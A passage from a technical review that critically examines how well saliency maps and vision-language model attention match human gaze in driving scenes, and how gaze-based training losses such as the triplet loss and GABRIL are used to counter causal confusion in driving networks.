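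The best method on both counts measures an object's importance by covering it and running the network again. Its high faithfulness score is partly circular, as the researchers point out, because the faithfulness test also covers things. The other three methods score individual pixels or small regions. Of these, plain gradients got the best ratings for all three networks, but were the least faithful for two and the second least faithful for the third. The differences in ratings were small and only five people gave them, but the pattern fits the researchers' warning that judging explanations by human approval alone can favor ones that merely please people.

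A good match with human attention may also make an explanation less useful. In *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 68 people to predict which vehicles the detector Yolo would find in unusual driving scenes and which other things it would mistake for vehicles. The participants then studied Yolo's actual results on other pictures, about half of them with FullGrad-CAM++ maps as well, and made predictions for a new set.

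Seeing the results helped people predict the detector's false alarms, but the saliency maps gave no further benefit. Neither group got better at predicting which vehicles the detector would find or miss. On the deletion test, maps of the participants' gaze were about as faithful as the saliency maps. Qi and colleagues conclude that people were already looking at the features the detector used, so they learned little from the maps. Saliency maps also typically leave out objects that the detector missed, and a missed vehicle is the error that matters most on the road.

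### Gaze as ground truth in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still judge explanations by how well they match human gaze. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of image network on pictures of birds, chest X-rays and faces. They treated eye-tracking data as ground truth and called the match with it "fidelity", the word that Zhang and colleagues use for faithfulness. Each kind of network had its own saliency methods, so a difference in the match could come from the network or from the method. The result also depended on the measure used. On the X-rays, one network's maps overlapped almost perfectly with gaze by two measures but had almost no correlation with it.

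*There is More to Attention* puts plausibility ahead of other criteria and argues that a match with human gaze also gives some insight into how the network decides. Liu and colleagues' results partly support this for vehicle detectors, but not for classifiers.

Recorded gaze is also an imperfect measure of what convinces people. In *From Scene to Object*, 20 people with varied driving experience each judged 60 real driver-gaze maps and 60 model-generated ones. They accepted 88% of the generated maps as human, but only 56% of the real ones. Fitting an explanation more closely to recorded gaze could therefore make it less convincing, at least once it already looks roughly human.

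## Vision-language models and human viewers before an accident

Most networks compared with human gaze so far did one narrow job, such as predicting steering or finding vehicles. A vision-language model takes in pictures or video along with text and answers in words, so researchers can ask it the same question they ask a person. Ryu and Wallraven (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 30 drivers and five such models whether short dashcam clips were about to end in an accident. They also tracked the drivers' gaze and compared it with saliency maps from one of the models.

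### The accident videos

Fang, Yan and colleagues (2019) collected the videos from the web for *DADA-2000*, a dataset of 2,000 clips covering 54 kinds of accident. They marked the position of each crash object, the road user or obstacle involved in the collision. Twenty people with at least three years of driving experience watched the clips in a dimmed laboratory while imagining that they were driving, with at least five people watching each clip.

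Fang and colleagues concluded that drivers' attention can help predict accidents. The viewers' gaze converged once a crash object appeared. In about 80% of the frames around an accident, the brightest point of the gaze map was within 300 pixels of the object's centre.

But 300 pixels is a fifth of the picture's width. With a limit of 100 pixels, the viewers' gaze reached the crash object early in only about a third of the clips. In most kinds of accident the crash object is near the middle of the picture, so a fixed central point might often pass the 300-pixel test too. The viewers also had help that drivers don't get, because they watched 40 clips in a row that, where possible, all showed the same kind of accident.

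Human gaze isn't always the first to reach a hazard, either. In *DADA* (2019), a fuller study of the same videos, a network trained to predict gaze found crossing pedestrians earlier than the viewers did but did worse in some other kinds of accident. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* describes a clip in which the recorded gaze stays on the car that caused a first collision and misses the motorcycles and pedestrians approaching it.

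### One question for people and models

Ryu and Wallraven recorded new gaze data for 100 of these videos, half of which end in an accident, and called the result Attention-DADA. The "event" is the collision or, in the safe videos, the end of the recording. They cut the last half second, in which an impact would be obvious, and divided the six seconds before it into five two-second segments that overlap by one second.

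The 30 participants had held a licence for at least a year. After each segment they pressed a key to say whether an accident would happen within the next few seconds. Everyone watched all 500 segments in random order, so a participant could have seen the danger in a later segment and then recognised the street in an earlier one. This can't have helped much, because people did badly on the early segments.

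The models got the same instructions in six different wordings, with no training on the task. Ryu and Wallraven measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of accidents caught with the share of alarms that were right. They computed it separately for "accident" and "no accident" and averaged the two. Tossing a coin would score about 0.50, and always answering "no accident" would score 0.33.

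| Seconds before the event | 6.5–4.5 | 5.5–3.5 | 4.5–2.5 | 3.5–1.5 | 2.5–0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human viewers | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| o4-mini | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| InternVL-3 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
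| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with hint | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| o4-mini, with hint | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| InternVL-3, with hint | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

People improved steeply as the event came closer, while the models improved only a little. On the earliest segment, people scored below chance. Their later improvement came mainly from the accident videos, so early on they were probably answering "no accident" to nearly everything. The scoring counts that answer as wrong for an accident video, even though there may be nothing to see six seconds before the collision. The two best models could therefore have led early because they answered "accident" more readily, rather than because they predicted accidents better.

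Agreement among people also rose from 0.13 to 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The models stayed below 0.3, but their score compares each model's own answers across six wordings of the question, so it measures sensitivity to wording rather than disagreement between viewers.

The researchers tried two kinds of help. A hint in the text, such as an instruction to pay special attention to the vehicle, raised the scores by about 7%. Using the participants' gaze to highlight parts of the video raised them by about 4% for the three open models and less than 1% for the other two. The paper describes this highlighting both as brightening the places people looked at and as blurring the objects around them, so it is unclear exactly what the models received.

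### From two heatmaps to a ranking

For the open models, Ryu and Wallraven made saliency maps with a method called input-times-gradient. It multiplies each pixel's value by the effect that a slight change in that pixel would have on the output:

score(i) = xᵢ · ∂y/∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the pixel's value and y is the model's output. These maps consist of scattered specks, so comparing them pixel by pixel with smooth gaze maps would be unreliable. The researchers used other networks to divide each frame into seven categories: vehicles, people, road and other flat surfaces, traffic lights and signs, buildings and other structures, vegetation, and sky. For each category, they added up the map's values and divided the total by the area the category covers. Ranking the categories by these results gives one order of priority for the model and another for the human viewers.

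Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. Seven categories make 21 pairs, and

τ = (C − D) / 21

where C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, reversed ones −1, and unrelated ones about 0.

Ranking object categories makes the comparison possible, but the ranking no longer shows which vehicle mattered. If people watch a car pulling out and the model's map is bright on a parked one, both rankings can still put vehicles first. The score also weights every pair of categories equally, so swapping people and vehicles at the top lowers it from 1 to 0.90, and so does swapping vegetation and sky at the bottom.

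Dividing by area also makes "priority" a measure of gaze relative to size. Suppose the road covers 40% of the picture and gets 50% of the gaze, while a distant pedestrian covers 0.5% and gets 5%. The pedestrian scores 10 and the road 1.25, so the pedestrian ranks higher even though viewers looked at the road ten times as much. This may suit hazards, which are often small, but it also makes the ranking of small objects sensitive to eye-tracker errors and to gaze that smoothing spreads from adjacent areas.

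A fixed ranking that always puts vehicles and people near the top and the sky at the bottom might score quite well, as a central map does. The paper reports neither this control nor a model with random weights.

### Below the human ceiling

Ryu and Wallraven measured a human ceiling, which DR(eye)VE couldn't provide, by comparing each participant's ranking with the combined ranking of the others. InternVL-3, the best of the open models, scored below this ceiling by about the same amount in all five segments. Neither kind of help made a visible difference. The ceiling is the score of a typical person, and a model could in principle exceed it because combining many people's rankings averages out individual habits.

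Ryu and Wallraven also compared participants' gaze maps with one another and found correlations between 0.71 and 0.75, a useful benchmark for scores on accident videos. The similarity between people changed significantly from the third segment to the fourth in the accident videos but didn't change in the ordinary videos. They take this as evidence that people redirect their attention as danger develops.

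This evidence is weak because the correlation only rose from 0.71 to 0.74, and it measures how similar people's gaze was, not where they looked. If gaze converges before a crash, as Fang and colleagues found, the similarity should also have increased towards the end, but it was 0.72 in the first segment and 0.73 in the last.

Four example clips illustrate when the model agreed with people. In two of them, people's priorities stayed much the same over time, and tau was between 0.62 and 0.95. In the other two, people's attention moved to new things, such as an overpass or an overhead sign, and agreement fell. The researchers conclude that models can match human attention when it is predictable but not when it shifts. That may be right, but they chose the clips by how well the model agreed with people, and four clips are too few to show a general pattern. A fixed ranking would also do well when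 human priorities are stable and badly when they change.

The saliency maps may also be inaccurate. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, used an image editor to remove objects from photographs one at a time and measured how much a model's description of the scene changed. They ranked the objects by this effect and compared the ranking with three kinds of heatmap from a small Qwen3-VL model. The average tau was between −0.34 and −0.24, so the heatmaps tended to rank the objects that mattered most to the description below those that mattered least. Input-times-gradient wasn't among the three, but nobody has shown that it does better on InternVL-3. Part of the measured gap between InternVL-3 and people may therefore come from heatmaps that misrepresent what the model relies on.

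### Do accurate answers come with human-like attention?

If human-like attention is a sign of sound reasoning, a model should agree with people more when it answers correctly. Ryu and Wallraven tested this under six conditions, using both accident videos and ordinary ones, each without help, with highlighting and with a text hint. They split the segments at the median accuracy and compared the tau values of the two groups.

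Average tau differed significantly between high-accuracy and low-accuracy segments only for ordinary driving with a text hint, and not in any of the accident conditions. In that condition, it was 0.481 for the 208 high-accuracy segments and 0.355 for the 42 low-accuracy ones. This means the model's ranking matched the human one on 74% of pairs in the first group and 68% in the second.

Even the one positive result is weak evidence. With six independent tests, there is about a 6% probability that at least one reaches the reported level (p < 0.01) by chance. The true probability is higher because the 250 segments come from only 50 videos and overlap in time. Easy scenes could also produce the pattern without any link between attention and reasoning. On a quiet road, people watch the road and the car ahead, the model's map is bright in the same places, and "no accident" is an easy answer.

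The negative results are also weaker than they look because the models were poor at predicting accidents. When a model barely beats chance, many of its correct answers are lucky guesses, and there is no reason to expect human-like attention to accompany them. A fairer test would need a model that predicts accidents well.

In Ryu and Wallraven's earlier virtual-reality study, *Seeing What Matters* (2025), 71 people drove towards a fork where one road led off a cliff and trees suddenly blocked the other. Thirty observers and several models then watched short clips and predicted which way each driver would go. People did better than the models except in the last moments before the event. As the event approached, the models became more accurate, but their agreement with human attention fell. The study used a single staged scenario, and the observers predicted a driver's choice rather than a hazard.

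*Mind the Gap* nonetheless ends by calling for models with "attention allocation patterns comparable to human experts", and states that trust can only be established this way. It makes sense to also check how a model reached its answer, because a model that is right for a bad reason may fail on an unfamiliar road. But agreement with human gaze is a useful check only if it distinguishes good reasons from bad ones, and in the accident videos it didn't even distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The text hint also improved InternVL-3's answers slightly without bringing its attention closer to people's. These results don't justify making human-like attention a condition of trust, though it may still turn out to matter in better models.

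### Asking a model where people would look

Other researchers ask the model where people would look instead of using a saliency map. Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, had GPT-4o list 20 to 25 such points in each of 33 pictures, then compared the points with the gaze of ten students. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.52 and an AUC of 0.81. Gemini Pro did a little better, with 0.57 and 0.84.

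Some of this is explained by the instructions, which told the model to give the most weight to faces, people, vehicles and hazards, and to favour the centre slightly. The study doesn't compare the results with a central map, and Bylinskii and colleagues' central blob had nearly as high an AUC on other photographs. Wang and Vallejo conclude that GPT-4o can identify regions of potential risk, but the students expected to have to choose the pictures they liked most and least, and weren't looking for risks.

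*Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* is a stronger study, with human gaze recorded on 4,887 pictures. Some people searched each picture for an object, such as a bottle, and others tried to memorise the whole picture. When the object was present, the points that Qwen3-VL listed for the search correlated at 0.73 with the searchers' gaze but only 0.15 with the memorisers'. When the object was missing, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.19, so the model must also have used information about where such objects usually are.

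Still, a good prediction of human gaze doesn't show which regions the model used. When the object was missing, Qwen3-VL often reached that decision before listing the places where the object might have been, so those places played no part in the decision. For both models in the study, internal attention weights matched human gaze less well than the model's answers did. In searches, the order of the listed points matched the order of human fixations barely better than a shuffled order did.

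A driving model could likewise predict human gaze correctly and base its accident warning on something else. To find out, researchers could ask it where a driver would look, remove whatever is there, and check whether the warning changes.

### Newer models and the hazard itself

The models in *Mind the Gap* date from 2025 or earlier and were not trained for the task, though such training helps. *Beyond the Beep* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score for predicting collisions rose from 0.57 to 0.66 after fine-tuning on 17,479 videos with descriptions. In *Observe Before You Alert*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen3-VL model to choose between staying silent, watching for longer and warning the driver. On a benchmark that includes DADA-2000, the model had an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.57 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without fine-tuning.

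People don't always outperform specialised networks. In *A Gaze Data-based Comparative Study to Build a Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2021), a network built to anticipate crashes did so at least 1.02 seconds earlier than human viewers on average. But an early warning can rest on a bad cue, as the suspiciously early alarms from Karim and colleagues' network suggest.

General models scored near chance in 2025, and newer ones often give false warnings. *PaSBench-Video* (2026) tested the newer models on 105 dashcam clips with no risk. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a false warning in 97% of the clips, Claude Opus 4.7 in 82%, GPT-5.4 in 51% and Gemini 3 Flash in 33%. A model that warns about nearly everything will also warn before nearly every accident, and its heatmap could be bright on the hazard each time.

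Vision-language models can be compared with people without heatmaps by removing objects from photographs and measuring how the descriptions change. Wen and colleagues did this with 19 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and with 227 people who described the same photographs. The models' rankings of which objects mattered had an average tau of 0.37 to 0.51 with the human ranking, compared with 0.58 between two groups of people. The models' descriptions depended more than people's on large and central objects, and less on whether a person was in the scene. The photographs showed everyday scenes rather than roads, but a driving model with the same tendencies would be slow to react to a small pedestrian at the edge of the picture.

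*Same Clip, Different Moment* (2026) tests how well six leading vision-language models and a group of people recognize road hazards in the same video frames. The models also judged 207 edited versions with the road user causing the danger erased. All six models were worse than the average person at telling the start of a hazard from the harmless moments before it. Some often warned when nothing was wrong, and others still gave no warning half a second before impact.

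Erasing the road user from the clips stopped between 49% and 77% of the warnings that the models had given before impact, so many of those warnings depended on the hazard. Agreement scores could not have shown this. The researchers also checked 100 of the edited clips by hand and had a person judge them without knowing what had been erased. As expected, the warnings did not stop in the same way when the edit had failed and the road user was still visible. The models most prone to warn often kept warning after a successful edit, even when the human observer saw nothing to warn about.

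## Training a driving network to respond to what drivers look at

Gaze can be used during training to influence what a network learns to depend on. Researchers have used it as a mask or extra input, to modify dropout, as something the network must predict, and as a training loss, which is a penalty that training tries to reduce. *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents* (Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues, 2024) used a training loss and found that the network's driving and its match to drivers' gaze did not always improve together.

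### Four ways to use gaze

In *Human Visual Attention Prediction Boosts Learning & Performance of Autonomous Driving Agents*, Makrigiorgos, Shafti and colleagues (2019) used predicted human gaze to mask the pictures given to a driving network. They recorded 2.7 hours of gaze from people driving in a virtual-reality version of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and trained a network to predict it. They then multiplied each camera picture by the predicted gaze map, which blacked out nearly everything outside the predicted gaze area. A driving network that received only these masked pictures did almost as well as one that received whole pictures, with an average error of 0.0168 against 0.0153. When they used the average gaze map as a fixed mask instead, the error rose to 0.0385. The gaze predictor had evidently picked out useful parts of each scene that the average map, a central blob,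 missed.

Their best network received both the whole picture and the masked one, and its error was 0.0114, which was 25.5% lower than with whole pictures alone. This network also had a second image-processing branch, and they didn't test a two-branch network without gaze, so some of the improvement may come from its larger size. They compared the networks' outputs with recorded driving and never had the networks drive.

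In *M2DA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) let their network drive in the CARLA simulator. They describe their work as the first to bring driver attention into end-to-end driving, but Makrigiorgos and colleagues had done so five years earlier. Their gaze predictor was trained on four datasets, including DR(eye)VE, BDD-A and DADA-2000, and its output changes the weight of each part of the front camera's image. CARLA's driving score multiplies the percentage of a route that the car completes by a factor that shrinks with each infraction. Adding gaze to the rest of the network raised this score from 69.8 to 72.6 on ten long routes, with a spread of more than 5 points in both cases. With gaze, the car committed fewer infractions but completed less of its routes (89.7%, down from 95.1%).

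With masks like these, the car needs a gaze map for every frame while it is driving, so a gaze predictor must run alongside the driving network, and its errors can affect that network. The same is true of gaze-modulated dropout, which Chen, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2019. This method still switches off parts of the network at random, but it keeps more of the units that process places where a driver would look. Biswas and colleagues point out that its tests covered only motorway driving, which mostly involves staying in lane.

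A network that predicts gaze as a side task does not need a separate gaze map when it drives. In *Enhancing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems Through Synchronized Human Behavior Data*, Duan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to output a driver's gaze map along with its planned path, hoping that learning one would help with the other. The gaze data came from 12 people driving in virtual reality. The driving score rose from 50.63 to 51.39 on Longest6, a set of 36 long routes in CARLA. Duan and colleagues call this a clear improvement, but the reported spread is 5 to 6 points. They also froze the part of the network that processes sensor data, so gaze could only change how the rest of the network used what that part already detected.

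When gaze is used in a training loss, the finished car also doesn't need gaze maps to drive. In *AEGIS*, the loss is the KL divergence between the network's attention weights and a predicted gaze map. It applies only to the first 500 steps of training, after which the network can adjust its attention freely. In an unfamiliar town, the gaze-trained network finished 62% of its car-following runs and 65% of its left turns without a collision, compared with 18% and 33% for the network trained without gaze.

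Much of that benefit may not require human gaze. In four other scenarios, where vehicles hid a pedestrian or a car, the researchers replaced the gaze maps with class activation maps, a precursor to Grad-CAM that uses no human data. The average success rate was 75% with gaze, 72% with class activation maps, 56% with no guidance and 51% with random maps. Using class activation maps roughly doubled the training time.

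The researchers also checked whether networks with more human-like attention earned a higher reward, a score for finishing quickly and avoiding collisions. The relation was statistically significant for left turns (p = 0.015) but not for car following (p = 0.19). Each test pooled 15 networks from three training methods, so if gaze training both raises reward and makes attention more human-like, the two will appear related even if neither affects the other.

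### Causal confusion

Imitation learning can teach a network to rely on a cue that accompanies the right action but doesn't cause it, a problem called causal confusion. Biswas and colleagues retell an example from de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, who described the problem in 2019. A camera inside a car films the road and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these images may learn to brake only when the indicator is on.

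Suppose a recording of 1,000 frames contains ten braking episodes of 20 frames each, and the brake indicator on the dashboard comes on and goes off one frame after the pedal. A network that brakes whenever the indicator is on will be wrong in only 20 frames, making it 98% accurate. Once it controls the car, it never brakes, because the indicator stays off until somebody brakes. A network trained without the dashboard in view would have to learn from the road, and might do worse on the recording but better in traffic. So a lower error on recordings, like the one Makrigiorgos and colleagues report, doesn't establish better driving.

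The false cue can be less obvious than an indicator. Biswas and colleagues cite another case in which the recordings included many cars standing still at lights. The network learned that a stationary car stays stationary and didn't move off when the light turned green.

De Haan and colleagues proposed finding the true causes by experiment, either by asking an expert what to do or by letting the network act and observing the result. N possible causes can form 2 to the power N sets, so twenty give more than a million, and a camera picture contains millions of values. Biswas and colleagues propose gaze as a guide that is easier to obtain, since drivers produce it anyway and some test cars already have cameras that could record it.

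They tested the idea on Learning by Cheating (LBC), a driving network from 2020. In LBC, a teacher network first learns to drive from an exact overhead map of its surroundings. A student network then learns to copy the teacher using only three camera pictures and a marker for the next point on the route. The student sometimes ran red lights, or stopped at one and never started again. It also set off while its own light was still red, when opposing traffic began to move.

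To see what the student relied on, the researchers made saliency maps by blurring one patch of the picture at a time. In one frame, the car was stopped at a red light that was about to turn green. Most of the saliency was at the base of the traffic light, which doesn't show the light's colour. The base might help the network judge how far away the light is, which matters for stopping, but it can't help the network judge when to go. This is a single frame, and the researchers don't report how often the saliency was misplaced like this.

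### Blurring what the driver looked at

The training method uses the same kind of blur. For each frame, a program makes one copy with the looked-at places blurred and another with everything else blurred. The loss then compares how far each blur moves the network's internal representation, the numbers it computes on the way to an action:

L = max(0, d(x, x_rest) − d(x, x_gaze) + α)

Here x is the original picture, x_gaze is the copy with the places drivers looked at blurred, and x_rest is the copy with everything else blurred. d is the distance between two internal representations, and α is a fixed margin. This is a triplet loss because it compares three pictures.

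Suppose α is 1, blurring the places drivers looked at moves the representation by 2, and blurring the rest moves it by 3. The loss is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, so training makes the network more sensitive to the places drivers looked at and less sensitive to the rest. If the distances become 2.5 and 1, the sum is 1 − 2.5 + 1 = −0.5. The loss is zero when the sum is negative, so it no longer changes the network.

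This loss acts on how the network responds when the picture changes. That is an advantage over the loss in *AEGIS*, which acts on attention weights, because a high weight can have little effect on the output. The formula only requires the network to react more, by a margin of α, to the places the driver looked at than to other places. A network could meet that requirement and still react to the base of the traffic light, although Biswas and colleagues write that the loss makes it independent of things the driver didn't look at.

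The triplet loss also doesn't specify what the reaction should be. A network that speeds up at a red light can satisfy it as well as one that brakes. For most of their tests, the researchers therefore added it to the ordinary imitation loss, which penalises driving that differs from the example:

total loss = imitation loss + 0.1 · L

The method assumes that drivers look at the causes of their actions, and that nothing else in the picture would change their decision. But drivers can keep their lane using peripheral vision, so the loss may train the network to give less importance to lane markings. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but think drivers are unlikely to monitor something important with peripheral vision alone. They also mention that some causes, such as lighting, have no particular place in the picture, and that a blurred picture is unlike anything the camera would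 normally record.

A long time window makes the assumption easier to defend. Each gaze map covers the previous 15 seconds, so it can include a traffic light that the driver checked earlier and still remembers. The simulator records the 3D position of each gaze point, so a program can place the point correctly in the current image without the homographies that caused errors in DR(eye)VE. This works for stationary objects such as traffic lights, but a car that the driver looked at ten seconds ago will usually have moved, leaving the gaze point on empty road.

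### Seventy minutes of human driving

The gaze data came from seven people who drove in virtual reality, following road signs to a destination. Three got motion sickness and couldn't finish, and four recordings failed. That left 17 drives of about four minutes each, or roughly 70 minutes in total. The original LBC network had learned from at least five times as much driving, all of it done by a rule-based program with direct access to the simulator's data.

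All the drivers had held a licence for more than a year. Biswas and colleagues say that a system for real roads would need a much higher standard, with several people independently checking that the driving is safe enough to copy.

The researchers trained the finished LBC network further in several ways. "Mixed" data combines the human drives with the rule-based program's drives, which have no gaze data, so the triplet loss applies only to the human part. They tested each version on Longest6 and measured how much its attention overlapped with human gaze, using the intersection-over-union (IoU) of the two maps.

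| Further training | Driving data | Driving score | IoU with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | – | 7.01 | 0.13 |
| Triplet loss only | Human | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Imitation and triplet loss | Human | 4.82 | 0.19 |
| Imitation loss only | Mixed | 7.81 | 0.12 |
| Imitation and triplet loss | Mixed | 9.61 | 0.18 |
| Imitation and triplet loss, simulated gaze | Rule-based program | 10.76 | 0.13 |

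The network that matched human gaze most closely drove worst, and the best-driving network matched gaze no better than the original network. On their own, these results make gaze training look worse than it is, because the network that scored 0.42 was trained further on the triplet loss alone, which didn't reward correct steering or braking. It probably lost much of what it had learned, a common problem called catastrophic forgetting. Training on the small human dataset seems to harm driving even when the imitation loss is included, since that network scored only 4.82. Nobody ran the same training without gaze, so the effect of gaze on that score is unknown.

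The two mixed-data networks give the fair comparison because they differ only in the triplet loss. Adding gaze through this loss raised the driving score from 7.81 to 9.61 and the overlap from 0.12 to 0.18, so driving and agreement with drivers improved together. The short version of the paper, published in 2024, reports only these two results and the original network's, omitting the cases where driving and agreement diverged.

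The 1.8-point improvement could be due to chance. Biswas and colleagues give one score per network, with no spread. On a similar set of long routes, Xu and colleagues list a score of 12.3 for LBC, with a spread of 2.0, which is larger than the improvement.

The overlap figures have a different weakness, because the researchers measured saliency with the same blur and settings they had used in training. A network that has learned to react when looked-at places are blurred should show more saliency there under the same test, but it might react to a traffic light disappearing or changing colour just as it did before this training. Whatever the saliency test, agreement with gaze is a weaker check on a network trained to produce it.

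The overlap is modest even after gaze training. If the two regions are the same size, an IoU of 0.18 means they share about 31% of their area, compared with 21% for an IoU of 0.12. The paper doesn't give the overlap for a fixed central map, or mention keeping any of the human drives out of training for this test.

### Simulated gaze

The best driving network in the table was trained on simulated gaze. A small program generates this gaze by fixing it on one object in the scene for a while, then moving it to another. The program chooses the most important object in view for 80% of these moves and a random one for the rest. From most to least important, it ranks the vehicle in front, pedestrians, stop signs, traffic lights, the vanishing point and oncoming vehicles.

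The simulated gaze doesn't look much like human gaze. The program updates twice a second, and the chance of staying on the same object starts at 99% and falls by one percentage point each time. An average look therefore lasts about six seconds, far longer than a human fixation, though it ends sooner if the object leaves the picture or gets more than 20 metres away. The simulated gaze is closer to a list of important objects that the researchers wrote themselves, and it relies on exact positions that only a simulator can supply.

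Biswas and colleagues attribute the higher score to simulated gaze being a "cleaner" sign of what should cause the driver's actions. That may be so, but the driving data also changed. This network, like the original, copied the rule-based program, so it avoided any harm from training on human drives. Crediting the improvement to simulated gaze alone would require a comparison run on the same data with no gaze.

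The result shows that a network can drive better without attending more like a person. The network scored 3.75 points higher than the original, with the same overlap of 0.13. This result and the class activation maps in *AEGIS* suggest that much of the benefit of gaze training may come from directing a network towards relevant objects, whether or not people identify those objects.

### What a driving score of 10 means

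The driving score runs from 0 to 100, so all six versions drove badly. *MVAdapt* (2026) lists the factors by which each infraction reduces it: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that completes 40% of a route, hits two vehicles and runs one red light scores

40 · 0.6 · 0.6 · 0.7 ≈ 10

which is about what the two best versions managed on average.

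The score can also reward a car for stopping early on long routes, as Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) note in *LEAD*. A car that stops halfway without an infraction scores 50, while one that hits two vehicles but finishes the route scores 36. This matters for LBC, which is known both to run red lights and to fail to start again after stopping. Biswas and colleagues don't report route completion or infraction counts, so it isn't clear which fault gaze training reduced, if either. Showing that LBC ran fewer red lights would have been much more direct evidence against causal confusion.

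They chose LBC, which they acknowledge was already outdated, because newer networks need far more data. TransFuser, one of the newer networks they considered, scored only 0.53 when trained on as little data as LBC. In Xu and colleagues' comparison on Longest6, TransFuser scored 47.3 with its full training set, M2DA scored 64.5 with predicted gaze, and the rule-based expert scored 76.9. *MeanFuser* (2026), a planner that doesn't use gaze, reports a score 22.78 points above TransFuser's.

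Much recent work uses a newer version of the benchmark, Longest6 v2, whose scores aren't comparable with the older ones. Nguyen and colleagues' network scored 62 on it in December 2025, against 73 for the expert program. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later reported 36, and *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reported 39.89. Both papers present their results as the best so far, but they leave the 62 out of their comparisons. Scores are much higher on Bench2Drive, whose routes are only about 150 metres long, and *ROSE-Drive* (2026) reaches 97.71 there.

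None of these v2 results depends on human gaze. Part of the improvement in *LEAD* came from changing the expert program that the network copied. The original expert could react to cars and pedestrians outside the network's camera view. In the resulting training data, the car could brake for no visible reason, and the network might learn to associate the braking with something irrelevant in the picture. Nguyen and colleagues made the expert ignore road users that weren't visible to the network, and drive more cautiously where the network would be uncertain. Training an otherwise unchanged network on the new drives raised its score on Longest6 v2 from 22.5 to 34.1.

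LBC's teacher also had information that its student lacked, which may have caused some of the student's confusion. If so, changing the teacher might have helped more than adding gaze. Human drivers are better teachers in this respect because they can react only to what they perceive, although they can turn their heads and see things that the car's fixed cameras may miss.

Biswas and colleagues had to infer the false cues from saliency maps and driving errors, so it is hard to tell whether gaze training removed them. A more direct test is to add a known false cue to the training images and check whether the network still relies on it. Researchers later did this with a gaze-trained network called GABRIL.

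## Gaze training as a remedy for misleading cues: GABRIL and AutoFocus-IL

GABRIL is a training loss that pulls a network's internal activity towards the places where a human demonstrator looked (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025). The *GABRIL* paper added a misleading cue to Atari video games, and a follow-up study added one to driving.

### How the penalty works

The penalty acts on the network's last convolutional layer, the same kind of layer that Grad-CAM uses, with one small grid for each learned pattern. At each position, the program takes the size of every grid's response, ignoring its sign, and averages over the grids. A softmax function turns these averages into shares that add up to one. Enlarged to the size of the picture, the shares form an activation map A, which training compares with a gaze mask g:

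total loss = imitation loss + λ · (1/M) Σᵢ (Aᵢ − gᵢ)²

Here M is the number of pixels and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the picture has only two regions, a traffic light and a brake indicator on the dashboard, and the driver looked at the light. The mask is then (1, 0). If the average activity is 1 at the light and 3 at the indicator, the softmax gives shares of 0.12 and 0.88, and the penalty is 0.78. If training reverses the two activities, the penalty falls to about 0.01. However, the indicator still produces some activity, which later layers could use to decide when to brake.

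As with other gaze losses, the mask appears only in training, so the finished network doesn't need gaze.

The mask combines gaze from the current frame with gaze from the frames before and after it:

g = Σⱼ α^|j| · N(pᵢ₊ⱼ, γ · β^(−|j|)), scaled to peak at 1

N is a bell-shaped function, pᵢ₊ⱼ is the gaze point j frames away, and the second entry is the function's width. For driving, α is 0.8, so a look five frames away counts about a third as much as a current one. Past gaze stands in for the driver's memory, and future gaze helps because people often look at things just before they matter. However, the mask peaks at 1 while the activation map sums to 1 over all positions, so the printed formula favours activity concentrated where the mask is brightest, and a quick glance at a mirror or a light may count for little.

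Banayeeanzade and colleagues also give a proof to motivate the method. They call a network robust if changing the false cues from t to t′, while holding the true causes s fixed, leaves its actions the same:

P(action | do(s, t)) = P(action | do(s, t′))

The "do" means that somebody sets these things deliberately instead of observing them. The proof assumes that false cues never affect where the driver looks, and that the network's internal activity can be worked out exactly from the gaze map. The action then depends only on the gaze map, so a false cue can't change it. But such a network would encode that the driver looked at a traffic light, but not the light's colour. The researchers acknowledge that a useful network has to encode more than gaze, which breaks the second assumption, and that even experts get distracted, which breaks the first. The proof therefore doesn't cover the networks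 they trained.

### A false cue in Atari games

GABRIL recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games, along with the players' gaze. One version of each game had an indicator of the previous action added to the picture. Players often repeat an action from one frame to the next, so a network that copies the indicator imitates them well but fails once it acts by itself, as with the brake light on the dashboard.

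For each game and method, they trained eight networks and tested each with 100 random seeds. The table gives the average improvement in game score over a network trained by plain imitation on the same version of the game.

| Method | Without the false cue | With the false cue |
|---|---|---|
| Triplet loss | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Predicting gaze as a side task (GRIL) | 5.2% | 12.8% |
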